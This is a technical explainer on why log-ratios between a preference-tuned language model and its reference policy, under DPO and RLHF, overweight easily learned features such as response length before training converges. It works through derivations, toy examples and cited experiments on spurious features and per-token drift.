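# How length, formatting and other easily learned features dominate fine-tuning log-ratios

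## What the log-ratio records at the optimum and before it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities. Anyone who holds both versions of the model can compute the change for a response y to a prompt x:

log-ratio = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

Here π is the fine-tuned model, or policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before the fine-tuning under study. With natural logarithms, the log-ratio is measured in nats. A value of 0 means training left the response as likely as before, and a value of 2 means training made it e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

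One common family of training methods maximises a reward while penalising the policy for moving away from the reference policy. In theory, if this training reaches its optimum, the log-ratio equals the reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, so a researcher could recover the reward from the two sets of model weights. Real training seldom reaches the optimum, and some features of a response, such as its length, are much easier to learn than others, such as whether it is correct. The log-ratio of a partly trained policy may therefore largely reflect length, lists and hedging, even where the reward depended mostly on something else.

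### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. This model serves as the reference policy. It writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. To turn those marks into scores, developers need a model of choice, and most use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that

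P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards split the votes evenly. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then trains the policy on its own responses to maximise

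average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so β sets the penalty per nat of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that this penalty keeps the policy near the text on which developers fitted the reward model, the only region where that model is accurate. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

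### The optimum and its inversion

Fix one prompt and write the KL term as an average of log-ratios. The objective becomes the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −β log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))].

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses Z(x) and divide by it:

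π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*), an identity that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses in its proof. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique KL-regularised optimum. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics.

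Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward back:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which are far too many to enumerate. Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them, but not when we compare responses to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves both the Bradley-Terry preferences and the optimal policy unchanged. For example, adding 5 points to the reward for every answer to one question does not change the optimal policy. An answer to one prompt can therefore have a higher log-ratio than an answer to another prompt and still have a lower reward.

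The log-ratio also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. Doubling both the reward and β produces the same policy, so the log-ratio gives r/β, not r alone. If two responses to a prompt differ in reward by 1 and β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, their log-ratios at the optimum differ by 1/0.1 = 10 nats. If the reference policy produces the two equally often, the optimal policy produces the better one about 22,000 times as often as the other, although people would choose it only 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, which the same paper used for summarisation, the gap is 2 nats and the factor is 7.4. Someone who does not know β can still compare the sizes of two gaps, which is enough to study how much of the log-ratio is due to length.

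### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the inverted formula to work. Rafailov and colleagues substituted it into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z(x) cancels, and so obtained a loss that trains the policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l the loss is

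−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

β times the log-ratio is called the implicit reward because it takes the place of the reward. At the start of training, it is zero for every response because the policy and the reference policy are the same model. Each training step then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Each pair's weight in this update starts at ½, then shrinks if the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and grows if it ranks the pair wrongly.

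DPO training fits the log-ratio itself, while RLHF produces it as a by-product of training against a separate score. In both cases, whether the log-ratio can properly be called a reward depends on how close the policy comes to the optimum.

### How real policies miss the optimum

Training may stop before the optimum because it is too short or the learning rate is too small. By the identity above, a policy π then falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β·KL(π‖π*), which can be tiny even when the log-ratio is far from its optimal value. In the two-response example, a policy with a log-ratio gap of 5 nats, half the optimal 10, produces the better response 99.3% of the time and achieves 99.4% of the optimum's improvement over the reference policy. A flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that the log-ratio has reached r/β.

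Developers also stop training early on purpose. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two related losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Runs with a wide KL budget (a low β, which let the policy move far from the reference model) produced their best summaries after about a quarter of the data, then got worse. A developer who keeps the best checkpoint from such a run has a partially optimised policy, one whose training stopped before the KL-regularised optimum or could not reach it.

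More training steps do not help when the model cannot express the optimum. The derivation allowed π to be any distribution, but a network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the nearest implicit reward the network can express, where "nearest" gives more weight to pairs that occur often in the data. Their smallest example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the first. The second response, which is the best, loses probability, and the average reward drops below that of the reference policy. This happens even with unlimited data and exact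 minimisation. RLHF avoids that failure, but the reward still cannot be recovered from the log-ratio, because in their analysis, which holds for large β, a whole family of different rewards leads to the same policy.

A small β also carries the risk that the model concentrates its probability on a few valid outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that this tends to happen when the model cannot express its target, because a network that generates text token by token can easily concentrate on one sequence.

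Offline data cover very few of the possible responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a case with three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between those two, but also when it puts everything on the third response, which no one judged. With a single label per pair, the loss also keeps falling without limit as the gap between chosen and rejected widens. For a sufficiently flexible model, the number of training steps then affects the size of the log-ratio as much as β does. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that when an assumption behind the equivalence of the two objectives fails, a policy with a slightly wider gap than π* has a lower DPO loss, so DPO run to completion does not reach the RLHF optimum.

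### What counts as overweighting

Before the optimum, the log-ratio still weights features in the same proportions as the reward if the policy has learned them all to the same degree. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each extra hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a log-ratio of 10 nats for correctness and 1 nat per hundred tokens. A policy that has reached 5 nats and 0.5 nats is exactly the optimum for β = 0.2, so its log-ratio differs only in scale. But if a policy has reached 2 nats for correctness and 0.8 per hundred tokens, its log-ratio gives length too much weight. Between a correct answer and a wrong one that is a hundred tokens shorter, length accounts for 9% of the reward gap (0.1/1.1) but 29% of the log-ratio gap (0.8/2.8).

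A feature is overweighted when its share in the log-ratio exceeds its share in the reward used for training. To define these shares, we write both the reward and the log-ratio as a weighted sum of features plus a constant for the prompt, and measure each feature in units of its usual spread among responses to one prompt. A feature's share is the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The constants don't affect the shares, and β cancels. In the example, length is overweighted even though its weight, 0.8, is still below its final value of 1, because the weight on correctness is further behind.

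The definition depends on which features are listed, and when features are correlated, as length and detail are, the data may not determine how much to attribute to each. It also requires a reward to compare with the log-ratio. RLHF supplies one, but in DPO the comparison is with the hidden reward behind people's choices, so an experimenter has to build data from a known reward or fit a stand-in. Measuring the log-ratio alone is not enough to show overweighting. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that length explained 30–46% of the variance of the implicit reward on DPO policies' own responses, but this is overweighting only if length explains less of the variance of the hidden reward.

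Overweighting is also different from having a reward model that rewards length more than people would. The log-ratio of a policy trained to the optimum against such a model depends heavily on length, but it accurately reflects the reward model, which is where the error is.

### Three explanations for the same symptom

Park and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to identify the causes from a model's outputs alone. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the AI company Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. Preferred replies in that dataset averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy was writing answers almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

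One explanation is that the reward favors longer answers. The optimum magnifies small preferences, so even a gap of 3.9 tokens could lead to a much larger increase in length. Suppose that people's choices depended weakly on length and on nothing else, that the reference policy wrote the pairs, and that its lengths followed a normal distribution. If the reward per token is w and the variance of length is V, preferred answers are on average about wV tokens longer than rejected ones, and the optimum's answers are on average wV/β tokens longer than the reference policy's. At β = 0.1, a gap of 3.9 tokens therefore implies an increase of about 39, roughly half of what Park and colleagues saw. These assumptions are crude, since real lengths are skewed and quality also affects people's choices. Still, a policy much wordier than its training data could accurately reflect its reward.

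Another possibility is that length correlates with quality in the data. Longer answers often contain more information, so a model fitted to preference comparisons may attribute to length what people liked about the content. In RLHF, this error arises in the reward model, and the policy's log-ratio may reproduce it without overweighting length. DPO has no separate reward model, so the error enters the log-ratio directly.

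The remaining explanation is that the policy learns to write at length faster than it learns other features, and training stopped before it had learned much else. Park and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that DPO quickly lengthens answers but fails to pick up more complex preferences. When they continued their run for two full passes, however, length and KL divergence kept rising while the win rate, judged by GPT-4, never beat its early peak. This complicates the simplest version of the explanation, in which more steps alone would let quality catch up. It does not refute the idea, because GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and a win rate does not measure how much each feature contributes to the log-ratio.

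These explanations can all be true at once, and each needs a different test. If length itself raises the reward, the longer response in a matched pair (two responses with the same content but different surface features) will score higher, provided the scores come from the people's own judgements or a reward known in advance. If the data confound length with quality, new data in which the two vary independently should shrink length's share of the log-ratio. If training stopped too soon, that share should fall as the same run continues with the same data and reward.

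## Why quickly learned features weigh more before training converges

We can tell whether training stopped too soon by continuing the run, but only if we know how length's share of the log-ratio should change as training continues. We can calculate the expected change for a policy simple enough to solve exactly. The solution also shows that stopping early distorts the log-ratio only under certain conditions.

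### A policy with an exact solution

Describe each response by a short list of features φ(x,y), such as its length and its accuracy. Let training change the reference policy only by reweighting responses according to those features:

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x)

The product θ·φ is a weighted sum of the features, and Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is called a log-linear policy because its log-ratio is θ·φ minus a constant for each prompt. Training starts at θ = 0. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, r = w·φ, the KL-regularised optimum is θ = w/β.

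To find the route from 0 to w/β, take a single prompt and write m for the average features of the policy's own responses. Average reward minus β times the KL divergence then becomes

J(θ) = (w − βθ)·m + β log Z_θ.

The gradient of log Z_θ is m, and the derivative of m is Σ, the covariance matrix of the features under the policy. Differentiating J therefore gives Σ(w − βθ) − βm + βm, and the last two terms cancel. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent in very small steps, obeys

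dθ/dt = Σ(w − βθ),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. So long as every feature varies and none duplicates the others, the right-hand side is zero only at θ = w/β. The covariance has no effect on where training ends, but it shapes the whole path.

If the features are uncorrelated, each weight moves on its own, at dθ_i/dt = k_i(w_i − βθ_i), where k_i is the feature's learning speed. Holding k_i fixed, the solution is

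θ_i(t) = (w_i/β)(1 − exp(−βk_i t)).

In this equation k_i is the variance of the feature, since a feature that barely varies between responses gives training little to select on. The speed also depends on how the model encodes the feature. Suppose training adjusts a parameter u_i, and θ_i = a_i·u_i. The gradient with respect to u_i is a_i times the gradient with respect to θ_i, and each change in u_i moves θ_i a_i times as far, so the speed is multiplied by a_i². If we measure features in units of their usual spread, as in the definition of overweighting, every variance is 1 and k_i is a_i².

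Real training breaks the assumptions of this illustration. The derivation treats Σ as fixed, which is correct if the features are jointly normal under the reference policy, because exponential reweighting then shifts their means without changing their covariance. But real response lengths are skewed, and Σ generally changes as the policy moves. The derivation also assumes exact gradients and a given list of features, whereas PPO estimates gradients from noisy samples and a neural network can learn new features as it trains.

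### Equal rewards, unequal speeds

In a simple example, length and accuracy are uncorrelated features with unit variance and equal weight in the reward (w = 1 for both). β is 1, and the learning speed is 4 for length and 0.25 for accuracy. Both learned weights end at 1, but the weight on length gets there much sooner.

| Time t | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy | Length's share of log-ratio variance | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
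|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 99% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 95% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 71% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 51% | 0.98 |

Length accounts for exactly half of the true reward, but at t = 1 someone who read the log-ratio as a reward would conclude that the developers cared about almost nothing else. Shares of variance exaggerate the imbalance somewhat because they use squared weights. The definition of overweighting compares the weights themselves, and by that measure length's share is 82% at t = 1 and 61% at t = 4, still above the true 50%.

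As in the earlier two-response example, it is hard to tell from the training curve that length still dominates. By t = 4 the policy has made 93% of the possible gain in the objective, but length accounts for 71% of the variance.

Within a single run, the share of variance that length explains should fall as the KL divergence grows. In this model, the share instead rises with KL divergence when runs with different values of β are compared after the same number of steps. A smaller β puts the optimum further away without speeding up the early steps, so the policy has covered a smaller fraction of the distance after the same training time. At t = 4, length explains 99% of the variance with β = 0.1, even though the policy has moved 32 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.70 nats with β = 1. Interpreting a plot of length R² against KL budget therefore requires knowing whether the points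 come from a single run or from runs with different β.

### A feature that the reward gives no weight

Unequal speeds are not the only way to get a misleading log-ratio. Suppose the reward depends on accuracy alone, both features have unit variance and the same encoding strength, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy. With β = 1, the solution is

weight on accuracy = 1 − ½(exp(−0.5t) + exp(−1.5t))
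weight on length = ½(exp(−0.5t) − exp(−1.5t)).

At t = 1, the weight on accuracy is about 0.59 and the weight on length is about 0.19. Length gains weight because longer responses are more often accurate, so making them more likely raises the average reward. Once accuracy has enough weight, favouring length increases the KL penalty but adds little reward, so training starts to reduce the weight on length. That weight peaks at t ≈ 1.1, falls to 0.07 by t = 4, and reaches zero at convergence.

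Regressing the log-ratio on length alone would hide much of this. Length explains 48% of the variance at t = 1 and still 25% at convergence, when its weight is zero. That 25% is the square of the correlation between length and accuracy. An R² above zero therefore does not show that the policy puts any weight on length, even in a fully trained model.

The two effects combine when we keep the correlation at 0.5 and restore the encoding strengths that give speeds of 4 and 0.25. At t = 1, length has a weight of 0.42 and accuracy 0.18, so length has more than twice the weight of accuracy even though only accuracy counts toward the reward. By t = 4 accuracy is ahead, with 0.53 against 0.25, but the log-ratio is still a poor guide to the reward. At these speeds, even a weak correlation between length and accuracy gives length the early lead, as long as it exceeds 1/16.

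### Stopping early without distortion

Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. Natural-gradient training measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change, and to do so it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For a log-linear policy that matrix is Σ, which cancels the Σ in the gradient:

dθ/dt = w − βθ, so θ(t) = (w/β)(1 − exp(−βt)).

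Every weight is now the same fraction of its final value at each moment, so the log-ratio is always proportional to the reward, apart from the usual constant for the prompt. In the example with equal rewards, both weights are 0.22 at t = 0.25. Where length has no weight in the reward, its weight in the log-ratio stays at zero.

A policy trained by natural gradient until time t is the exact optimum for a larger penalty, β/(1 − exp(−βt)), which is about 4.5 when β = 1 and t = 0.25. Its log-ratio differs from the converged policy's only in scale, so the distortion in the earlier examples comes from unequal learning speeds and correlated features, and early stopping only preserves it.

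This is not a practical fix as it stands, because developers can only approximate the inverse of a language model's Fisher matrix, which has as many rows as the model has parameters, often billions. Adam, the optimiser used for most fine-tuning, adapts the step size for each parameter separately. That may even out some differences in learning speed, but a feature such as length is spread over many parameters, and Adam does not correct for correlations between them. The cancellation also assumes that the policy can express the reward.

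### The first steps of DPO

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its equation involves Δφ, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. For a log-linear policy, the prompt constant cancels within each pair, and the loss is −log σ(βθ·Δφ), which is logistic regression on feature differences. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that every pair has weight ½ at the start, so the first step moves θ in proportion to (β/2)μ, where μ is the average of Δφ over the dataset.

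If chosen responses are longer on average, the first training step increases the weight on length, whether people prefer long answers or something that tends to come with them. Even the small difference in length in Park and colleagues' data is enough to set the direction of that step.

The link to the RLHF equation is close. Suppose people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with reward w·φ, and the gaps in reward are small. Then μ is approximately ½Σ_Δ w, where Σ_Δ is the average of the products of the feature differences (their second-moment matrix). Expanding the DPO gradient to first order gives

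dθ/dt ≈ (β/4) Σ_Δ (w − βθ).

This equation is the same as before, except that its overall rate differs and it uses the dataset's pairs instead of the policy's samples, so the numerical examples still apply. The approximation is good while gaps in reward and implicit reward stay below about 1, where the line ½ + z/4 is within 0.02 of the sigmoid.

Beyond that range, the weight of correctly ranked pairs shrinks enough to affect training. If length alone ranks a pair correctly, that pair contributes less to later steps, so the model learns less about accuracy from it. The linear equation leaves this out, so it may understate how long accuracy lags behind.

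### An early theory and test of learning order

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) works out which preferences DPO learns first and tests the result on language models. The tests use Anthropic's persona dataset, which covers many traits, with 500 statements that fit each trait and 500 that do not. The prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement, and DPO trains it to answer Yes to the statements that fit the trait and No to the rest.

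A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer, the unembedding layer, uses the hidden state to compute a score for every possible next token. Im and Li average the hidden states of the statements that fit the trait, do the same for the statements that don't, and call the distance between the two averages preference distinguishability. When this distance is large, the trait is easy to detect from what the model already represents.

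Their Theorem 4.1 concerns DPO that trains only the unembedding layer W. After t steps with learning rate η, with high probability,

‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6βηt × distinguishability.

The proof assumes limits on the size and spread of the hidden states and on the learning rate. It gives an upper bound on how fast the weights move, which guarantees that a trait with low distinguishability moves them slowly. The bound doesn't rule out that a trait with high distinguishability also moves them slowly. A companion theorem partly addresses this. If the hidden states cluster tightly enough, then for a limited number of steps the boundary between Yes and No turns towards the difference between the averages at a rate at least proportional to distinguishability.

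Traits in the same dataset share each update. Let b_i be the difference between the two average hidden states for trait i. Im and Li prove that the first DPO step is proportional to b̄, the mean of all the b_i, and that it improves the model's answers on trait i in proportion to b̄·b_i. They call this product, divided by the length of b̄ and the length of the longest b_i, the trait's priority level. Suppose two traits have perpendicular differences, and the more distinguishable trait's difference is four times as long. The first step then improves that trait 16 times as much, because the factor of four counts once in the direction of the step and again in its effect. The speeds of 4 and 0.25 above differ by a factor of 16 for the same reason.

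In their first experiments, Im and Li trained only the unembedding layer of Llama-2-7B. Loss fell faster for more distinguishable traits across the five they tested, which ranged from "subscribes to average utilitarianism" (the least distinguishable) to "subscribes to Buddhism" (the most). The weights also moved faster for these traits, and roughly in a straight line, as the theorem suggests. When they trained on two traits at once, loss fell first on the trait with the higher priority level, and the gap in loss was wider when the gap in priority was wider.

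Training only the last layer keeps the hidden states frozen, so these runs do not show whether the order holds when the model can change its representation. Im and Li therefore repeated the tests with all the parameters of Llama-2-7B, using AdamW (a variant of Adam) for one pass through the data, and then with another open model, Mistral-7B. The models still learned the more distinguishable traits first, so AdamW's separate step size for each parameter evidently did not equalise the learning speeds.

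Full training also pushed the hidden states of fitting and unfitting statements further apart. Learning speeds therefore change during training, so the fixed k_i in the solved example is a simplification. The change also persists after training. When Im and Li reversed the labels and trained again, loss fell faster in a model that had already been through DPO than in the original one. The earlier training may have made the trait quicker to relearn in either direction.

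Im and Li show that DPO on real language models learns some preferences well before others, in an order that the model's initial representation largely predicts. Their runs do not test length against accuracy. Every answer is either Yes or No, so no response can be longer or better formatted than another, and the features that matter belong to the statement in the prompt. Two traits compete for the model's parameters, but never for credit within one response. Im and Li also had no known reward to compare the weights with, and a faster fall in loss does not show how much a feature is overweighted.

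### Are surface features the quick ones?

The argument also requires that length, lists and hedging be learned quickly. The clearest parallel comes from image classification. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) follows a classifier that learns to recognise birds in photographs where most landbirds appear against land. The background's contribution to the classifier's scores settled much sooner than the bird's. The paper also proves that, in a simplified network, the feature that merely accompanies the label is learned faster early in training.

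*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easily learned accompanying feature also slows learning of the core feature. A classifier needed more passes through the data to learn the core feature when the accompanying feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The accompanying feature produced the larger gradient only when its correlation exceeded a threshold. The solved example has a threshold of the same kind, at 1/16, but it comes from a linear equation with speeds fixed in advance.

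Image classifiers trained on labelled data are only loosely comparable to language models that start from a trained reference policy. A reference policy already represents the length of an answer and, to some extent, whether it is correct. Which of the two is easier to shift depends on the model and the task. For an arithmetic question that the model usually gets right, correctness could be learned faster than length. The comparison with classifiers makes it plausible that surface features are learned first, but the actual speeds have to be measured.

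Some evidence from preference training suggests that the make-up of the log-ratio changes during a run. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks a variant of DPO over several checkpoints and divides the implicit reward among positions in the response. Early in training, the gap between chosen and rejected responses was mostly in the middle and later parts. It then moved towards the beginning, and finally to the tokens that produce the answer. These results show that two checkpoints from the same run can spread the implicit reward quite differently over the same responses, but they don't show whether style or correctness caused the gap at each stage.

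### What more training does not cure

In the solved example, the weight on an unrewarded feature always disappears eventually. Moya and colleagues argue that in DPO it often persists however long training lasts. They divide features into core features, which determine people's preferences, and spurious features, which may correlate with those preferences in the data but do not affect them.

Setting the linearised DPO gradient to zero gives Σ_Δ θ = (2/β)μ. With one core feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

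θ_s = (2/β)(Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_sc μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_sc²),

where Σ_cc, Σ_ss and Σ_sc are the entries of Σ_Δ. The formula has two sources of lasting weight. One is a mean difference: chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average (μ_s is not zero). The other is a correlation between spurious and core differences (Σ_sc is not zero), through which weight leaks from the core feature to the spurious one. Their theorem holds that if either is present, the spurious weight is "generically" different from zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, stress that both sources are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind removes neither.

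The theorem requires a log-linear policy, small implicit-reward gaps, and no feature that is an exact combination of the others. "Generically" means that the theorem allows exceptions when the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. Such cancellation has probability zero for a mean and a covariance picked at random, but preference data are not random in this sense. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry model and their reward depends only on the core feature, then μ_s ≈ ½Σ_sc w_c and μ_c ≈ ½Σ_cc w_c, and the two terms cancel. In that case, the spurious feature is more common in chosen responses by just the amount that its correlation with the core feature implies.

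The same result holds without the approximation. DPO on a log-linear policy is logistic regression, and with unlimited data a correctly specified logistic regression recovers the true weights, including the zero weights of spurious features. In this setting, a spurious feature may gain weight early but loses it all by convergence. The theorem covers more kinds of data because it uses only the averages and second moments of the feature differences and does not assume that the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model.

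The choice of pairs can depart from the textbook setting. Suppose a developer takes every chosen response from a strong, wordy model and every rejected response from a weaker, terse one. The chosen response is then typically longer even when the two are nearly equal in quality, and no weight on quality can account for the difference. DPO therefore gives length a lasting weight, which accurately describes which responses are chosen in the dataset but misrepresents what people want.

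Length can also gain weight when the model represents the core feature imperfectly. Suppose people's choices depend only on quality, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Suppose also that the policy has only an estimate of quality, which has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality and errors unrelated to length. In the linear approximation, length ends up with 42% of the total weight at convergence, because it carries information about quality that the estimate misses. If the estimate were perfect, length would get no weight. More training steps or more pairs do not fix this, but a model that recognises quality better would help, as would data in which length and quality vary independently.

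Moya and colleagues also ran simulations that come close to a direct test, because they used a known reward and recorded the weights at every step. In a log-linear policy, those weights fully describe the log-ratio. The policy had five core and five spurious features and trained for 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, with β = 0.5 and 30 repetitions. In one setting, the feature differences had a nonzero average but were not generated by a model of human choice, and the spurious weights rose towards the lasting value that the formula predicts. In another, simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model and chose based only on the core features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights overshot and then drifted down, much as the weight on length does in the example where length has no weight in the reward.

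In the Bradley-Terry setting, the weights finished above the predicted level. Moya and colleagues attribute this to implicit-reward gaps that had grown too large for the linear approximation. The run may also have been too short, since the exact solution with unlimited data is zero. A sample of 10,000 pairs leaves some random weight in any case.

They also trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. The correct choice depended on price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details such as lobby size were correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly on 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the irrelevant details were uncorrelated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. These drops show that a real language model relied heavily on planted spurious features. The scores come from the end of training, so we can't tell from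 them how much of this reliance further steps would have removed. It would help to repeat the reversed-correlation test at successive checkpoints of a longer run. If accuracy kept rising, that would suggest training was unfinished, whereas a plateau well below 92% would suggest a problem with the data or the model's representation of quality.

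## How summing over tokens lets small shifts grow with length

The solved examples gave length a single weight, as if a model could turn one dial to lengthen its answers. In fact, a language model writes one token at a time, and fine-tuning changes the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a response is the product of these token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

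log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T, where ℓ_t = log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response and y_<t stands for the tokens before position t.

Suppose training has made each token of ordinary prose about 2% more likely, or 0.02 nats per token. This adds 2 nats to the log-ratio of a 100-token answer and 8 nats to that of a 400-token answer. Suppose also that the short answer contains the right number, for which training has added another 3 nats, and that the long answer contains a wrong number, which training has not made more likely. The right answer then totals 5 nats and the wrong one 8. With these figures, a wrong answer outranks a right one whenever it is more than 150 tokens longer.

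The same drift can dominate a regression. If lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and half of the answers at each length are correct, the drift contributes a variance of 4 and correctness a variance of 2.25. The R² for length is then 64%, even though every token except the number moved only slightly.

### Why the sum has no length trend at the optimum

At the exact KL-regularised optimum, summing over tokens does not favour long responses, because the token terms cancel.

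To see why, stop a response after t tokens and consider all the ways the reference policy might finish it. Define V_t as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over those endings. Before the first token, every response is still possible, so V₀ = β log Z(x). After the last token only one ending remains, so V_T = r(x,y). Summing the formula for π* over all endings gives the optimal probability of the first t tokens, which is the reference probability times exp(V_t/β)/Z(x). Dividing this by the same expression for t − 1 tokens gives

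ℓ_t = (V_t − V_{t−1})/β.

When we add these terms, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is (V_T − V₀)/β = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), regardless of the number of tokens. If two responses to the same prompt have equal rewards, they have equal log-ratios, even if one is ten times as long.

In the arithmetic example, suppose r/β is 3 for a right number and 0 for a wrong one, the reference policy gets the number right half the time, and the preceding wording doesn't predict which number follows. Then log Z = 2.36. At the optimum, every token has a log-ratio of zero except the number, which has +0.64 if it is right and −2.36 if it is wrong. If the wording does predict the number, an opening that usually leads to a right answer has a positive log-ratio, and a wrong number after it has a correspondingly more negative one.

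The cancellation also limits the size of the total. If the reward divided by β ranges over 3 nats, no log-ratio at the optimum can exceed 3 nats in either direction, whereas a steady drift of 0.02 nats per token passes that limit after 150 tokens. A length trend among responses of equal reward therefore needs a per-token drift that does not cancel. This drift is not an error if the reward increases slightly with each extra token, but if the reward does not depend on length, it means the policy is not at the optimum.

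Little prevents this while DPO training is unfinished. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum. The earlier result on learning speed also suggests that drift could come early. A parameter that adds u to the log-ratio of every token affects the whole response in proportion to its length, which might have a variance of 10,000. A correct number either appears once in a response or doesn't appear, so its variance is at most 0.25. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since token probabilities must sum to one and no parameter can raise them all. But a habit of phrasing that recurs throughout a response does receive gradient each time it appears.

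### Why a policy's own samples tend to drift upward

On-policy samples are likely to show a positive drift for a more basic reason. The average of ℓ_t over the policy's own next-token distribution is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions, so it is positive wherever they differ.

Suppose each position has two equally good wordings, which the reference policy uses equally often, and training has shifted the split to 60/40. The favoured wording has a log-ratio of log 1.2 = 0.18 and the other log 0.8 = −0.22. On the trained policy's own samples, the average is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02 nats per token, the drift in the opening example. On the reference policy's samples, where the two wordings are equally common, the average is −0.02. The average total log-ratio therefore rises with length on the trained policy's samples and falls with length on the reference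 policy's. It could do either on text from other models, which many preference datasets contain, so correlations with length in such data may differ from those in the trained policy's own samples.

At the optimum of the arithmetic example, the average on-policy log-ratio is also positive, but it is only 0.50 nats and all of it comes from the number, so a longer answer doesn't increase it. The drift argument applies only when the policy spreads its changes along the whole response.

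It also needs a qualification about length. The average log-ratio over all of the policy's responses cannot be negative, but the average over responses of one particular length can be. For length T it equals

log [P_π(T)/P_ref(T)] + KL(π(·|x,T) ‖ π_ref(·|x,T)).

The first term is positive if training made that length more common and negative if it made it less common. The second term compares what the two policies write at that length, and it usually grows with T if the changes in wording are spread throughout the answer. If the trained policy writes fewer long answers, the first term could be negative enough to offset this growth.

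Some measured values are far above 0.02. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO and two length-normalised methods. Their best DPO run had a KL divergence of 55.0 from the starting model and an average response length of 119.8 tokens. If the KL figure is an average per response in nats, that is 0.46 nats per token. This is large enough to allow a substantial trend with length, but it doesn't establish one, because much of the divergence could come from the opening tokens.

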